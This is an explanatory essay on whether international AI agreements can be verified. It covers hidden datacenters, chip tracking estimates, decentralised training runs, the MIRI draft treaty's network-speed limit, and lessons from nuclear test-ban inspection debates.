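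Epoch AI tracks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI built and SpaceX now owns. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put gas turbines for the site across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Epoch AI's evidence includes permits for such turbines.

Public tracking also provides some information about China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Outsiders could therefore roughly measure a major Chinese site without China's help, but this doesn't show that they could find one that China wanted to keep secret.

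Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue held just 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, because Epoch AI had looked only for the largest sites. Some facts are hard to establish even for a visible site. For example, Epoch AI marks its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site as speculative.

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That gives observers some warning, but the warning time can be much shorter. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in about four months.

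### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Even a site with the equivalent of 10,000 could reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 290 days. Their upper limit is the number of chips whose owners nobody can identify, which they expect to be on the order of a million after further tracing.

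*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more optimistic. In its "Plan A", the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to monitored data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from those chips.

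The delay of a decade depends on the size of the monitored projects. The scenario assumes that the world has 200 million H100 equivalents in early 2029, with about half doing AI research, and that a hidden project has about 500,000. The monitored projects would then have about 200 times as much compute as the hidden one. The scenario also assumes that the monitored projects progress mainly by using more compute, since better algorithms might leak to the hidden project.

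Such a project could still exceed a limit on training compute quickly, because half a million H100s can do 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. The estimate may therefore reassure a government that fears losing a race, but it does little to reassure one that fears a single dangerous model.

Finding 98.5 percent of chips would also take far better information than the public has. Epoch AI could name the owners of about 78 percent. Its median estimate of smuggling to China, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about 3 percent of the 20.2 million total. Governments with access to sales records should do better. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to almost complete accounting in about three years, even though many of the necessary systems do not exist, according to the plan's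 own assessment.

### Reconstructing the past

If inspectors found a secret reprocessing plant after it had closed, they could take samples and learn something about when it ran and what it produced. But computation leaves no isotopic trace, and chips keep no record of past work.

If inspectors found a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s and estimated from old satellite pictures that it had been running for two years, they could conclude that it had done at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They would need logs, saved weights or testimony to learn whether it had trained one large model, many small ones or none. In North Korea, inspectors used samples to expose a false history without anyone's cooperation, but a false account of past computation could go undetected unless someone kept a record or talked.

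### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs normally take place in one data centre, or in a few joined by very fast links, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Researchers have developed decentralised training, in which the chips exchange results less often, so distant groups of chips can train a model together over ordinary internet connections.

The public examples of training on scattered chips are still small. Late in 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that volunteers in several countries had trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest public run of this kind by spring 2026 was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a frontier model, in 2025, which is about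 a thousand times as much. Covenant-72B used about half the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training.

The measured growth of decentralised training depends on the starting point. Epoch AI estimated around the end of 2025 that the compute in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs of any kind. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five years. But between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, compute grew only about 5-fold a year, which would leave the gap unchanged. Both were open projects by small organisations, so they provide little evidence of what a government could do with its own chips.

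For inspectors, the main effect is that no single site has to be large. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with about 5,000 chips that together do one big run. They think inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres under an agreement, and they would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret buildings. Falling compute needs are another reason to monitor small sites and track chips.

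The MIRI draft includes a limit on network speed to deal with this problem. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains the choice of 25 gigabits a second, which is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any home connection. The limit is meant to stop people joining unmonitored clusters together without affecting ordinary computer users. Better methods of decentralised training could make it less effective.

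Spreading out a project also creates more chances to discover it. If investigators had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. The staff at that site might lead them to the others. This overstates their chances if all the sites escape notice for the same reason, but the project would still need as many chips in total as it would at a single site, and somebody would have to buy, install and repair them.

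### How much doubt is acceptable

No search can prove that a country is hiding nothing, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the test ban talks of 1963 as an example. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the United States wanted seven.

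Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would give them a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits a 53 percent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits would have guaranteed finding a test. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

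The Soviet Union worried that inspectors would spy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this risk has prevented many agreements. A country must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but the same information can help the rival in a war. When no level of inspection can verify compliance without revealing too much, the countries go on arming. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, where American intelligence used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

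Daley expects the conflict to be worse for AI. Better analysis lets inspectors detect more from the same records, but also lets them infer more secrets. If a government withholds records for that reason, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more inspection.

Daley therefore considers a limited bargain between the United States and China, in which each would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Development would continue, and each side would get some warning of what the other was doing. This requires less certainty than a ban, because a government that misses a run loses some warning but isn't left as the only one obeying a limit. Daley accepts that even this bargain might fail if the leading country believed a secret lead would become permanent.

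Baker's history suggests that governments can accept more inspection over time. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors check their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Two governments that could not agree to open every suspicious building might still agree to a few visits a year.
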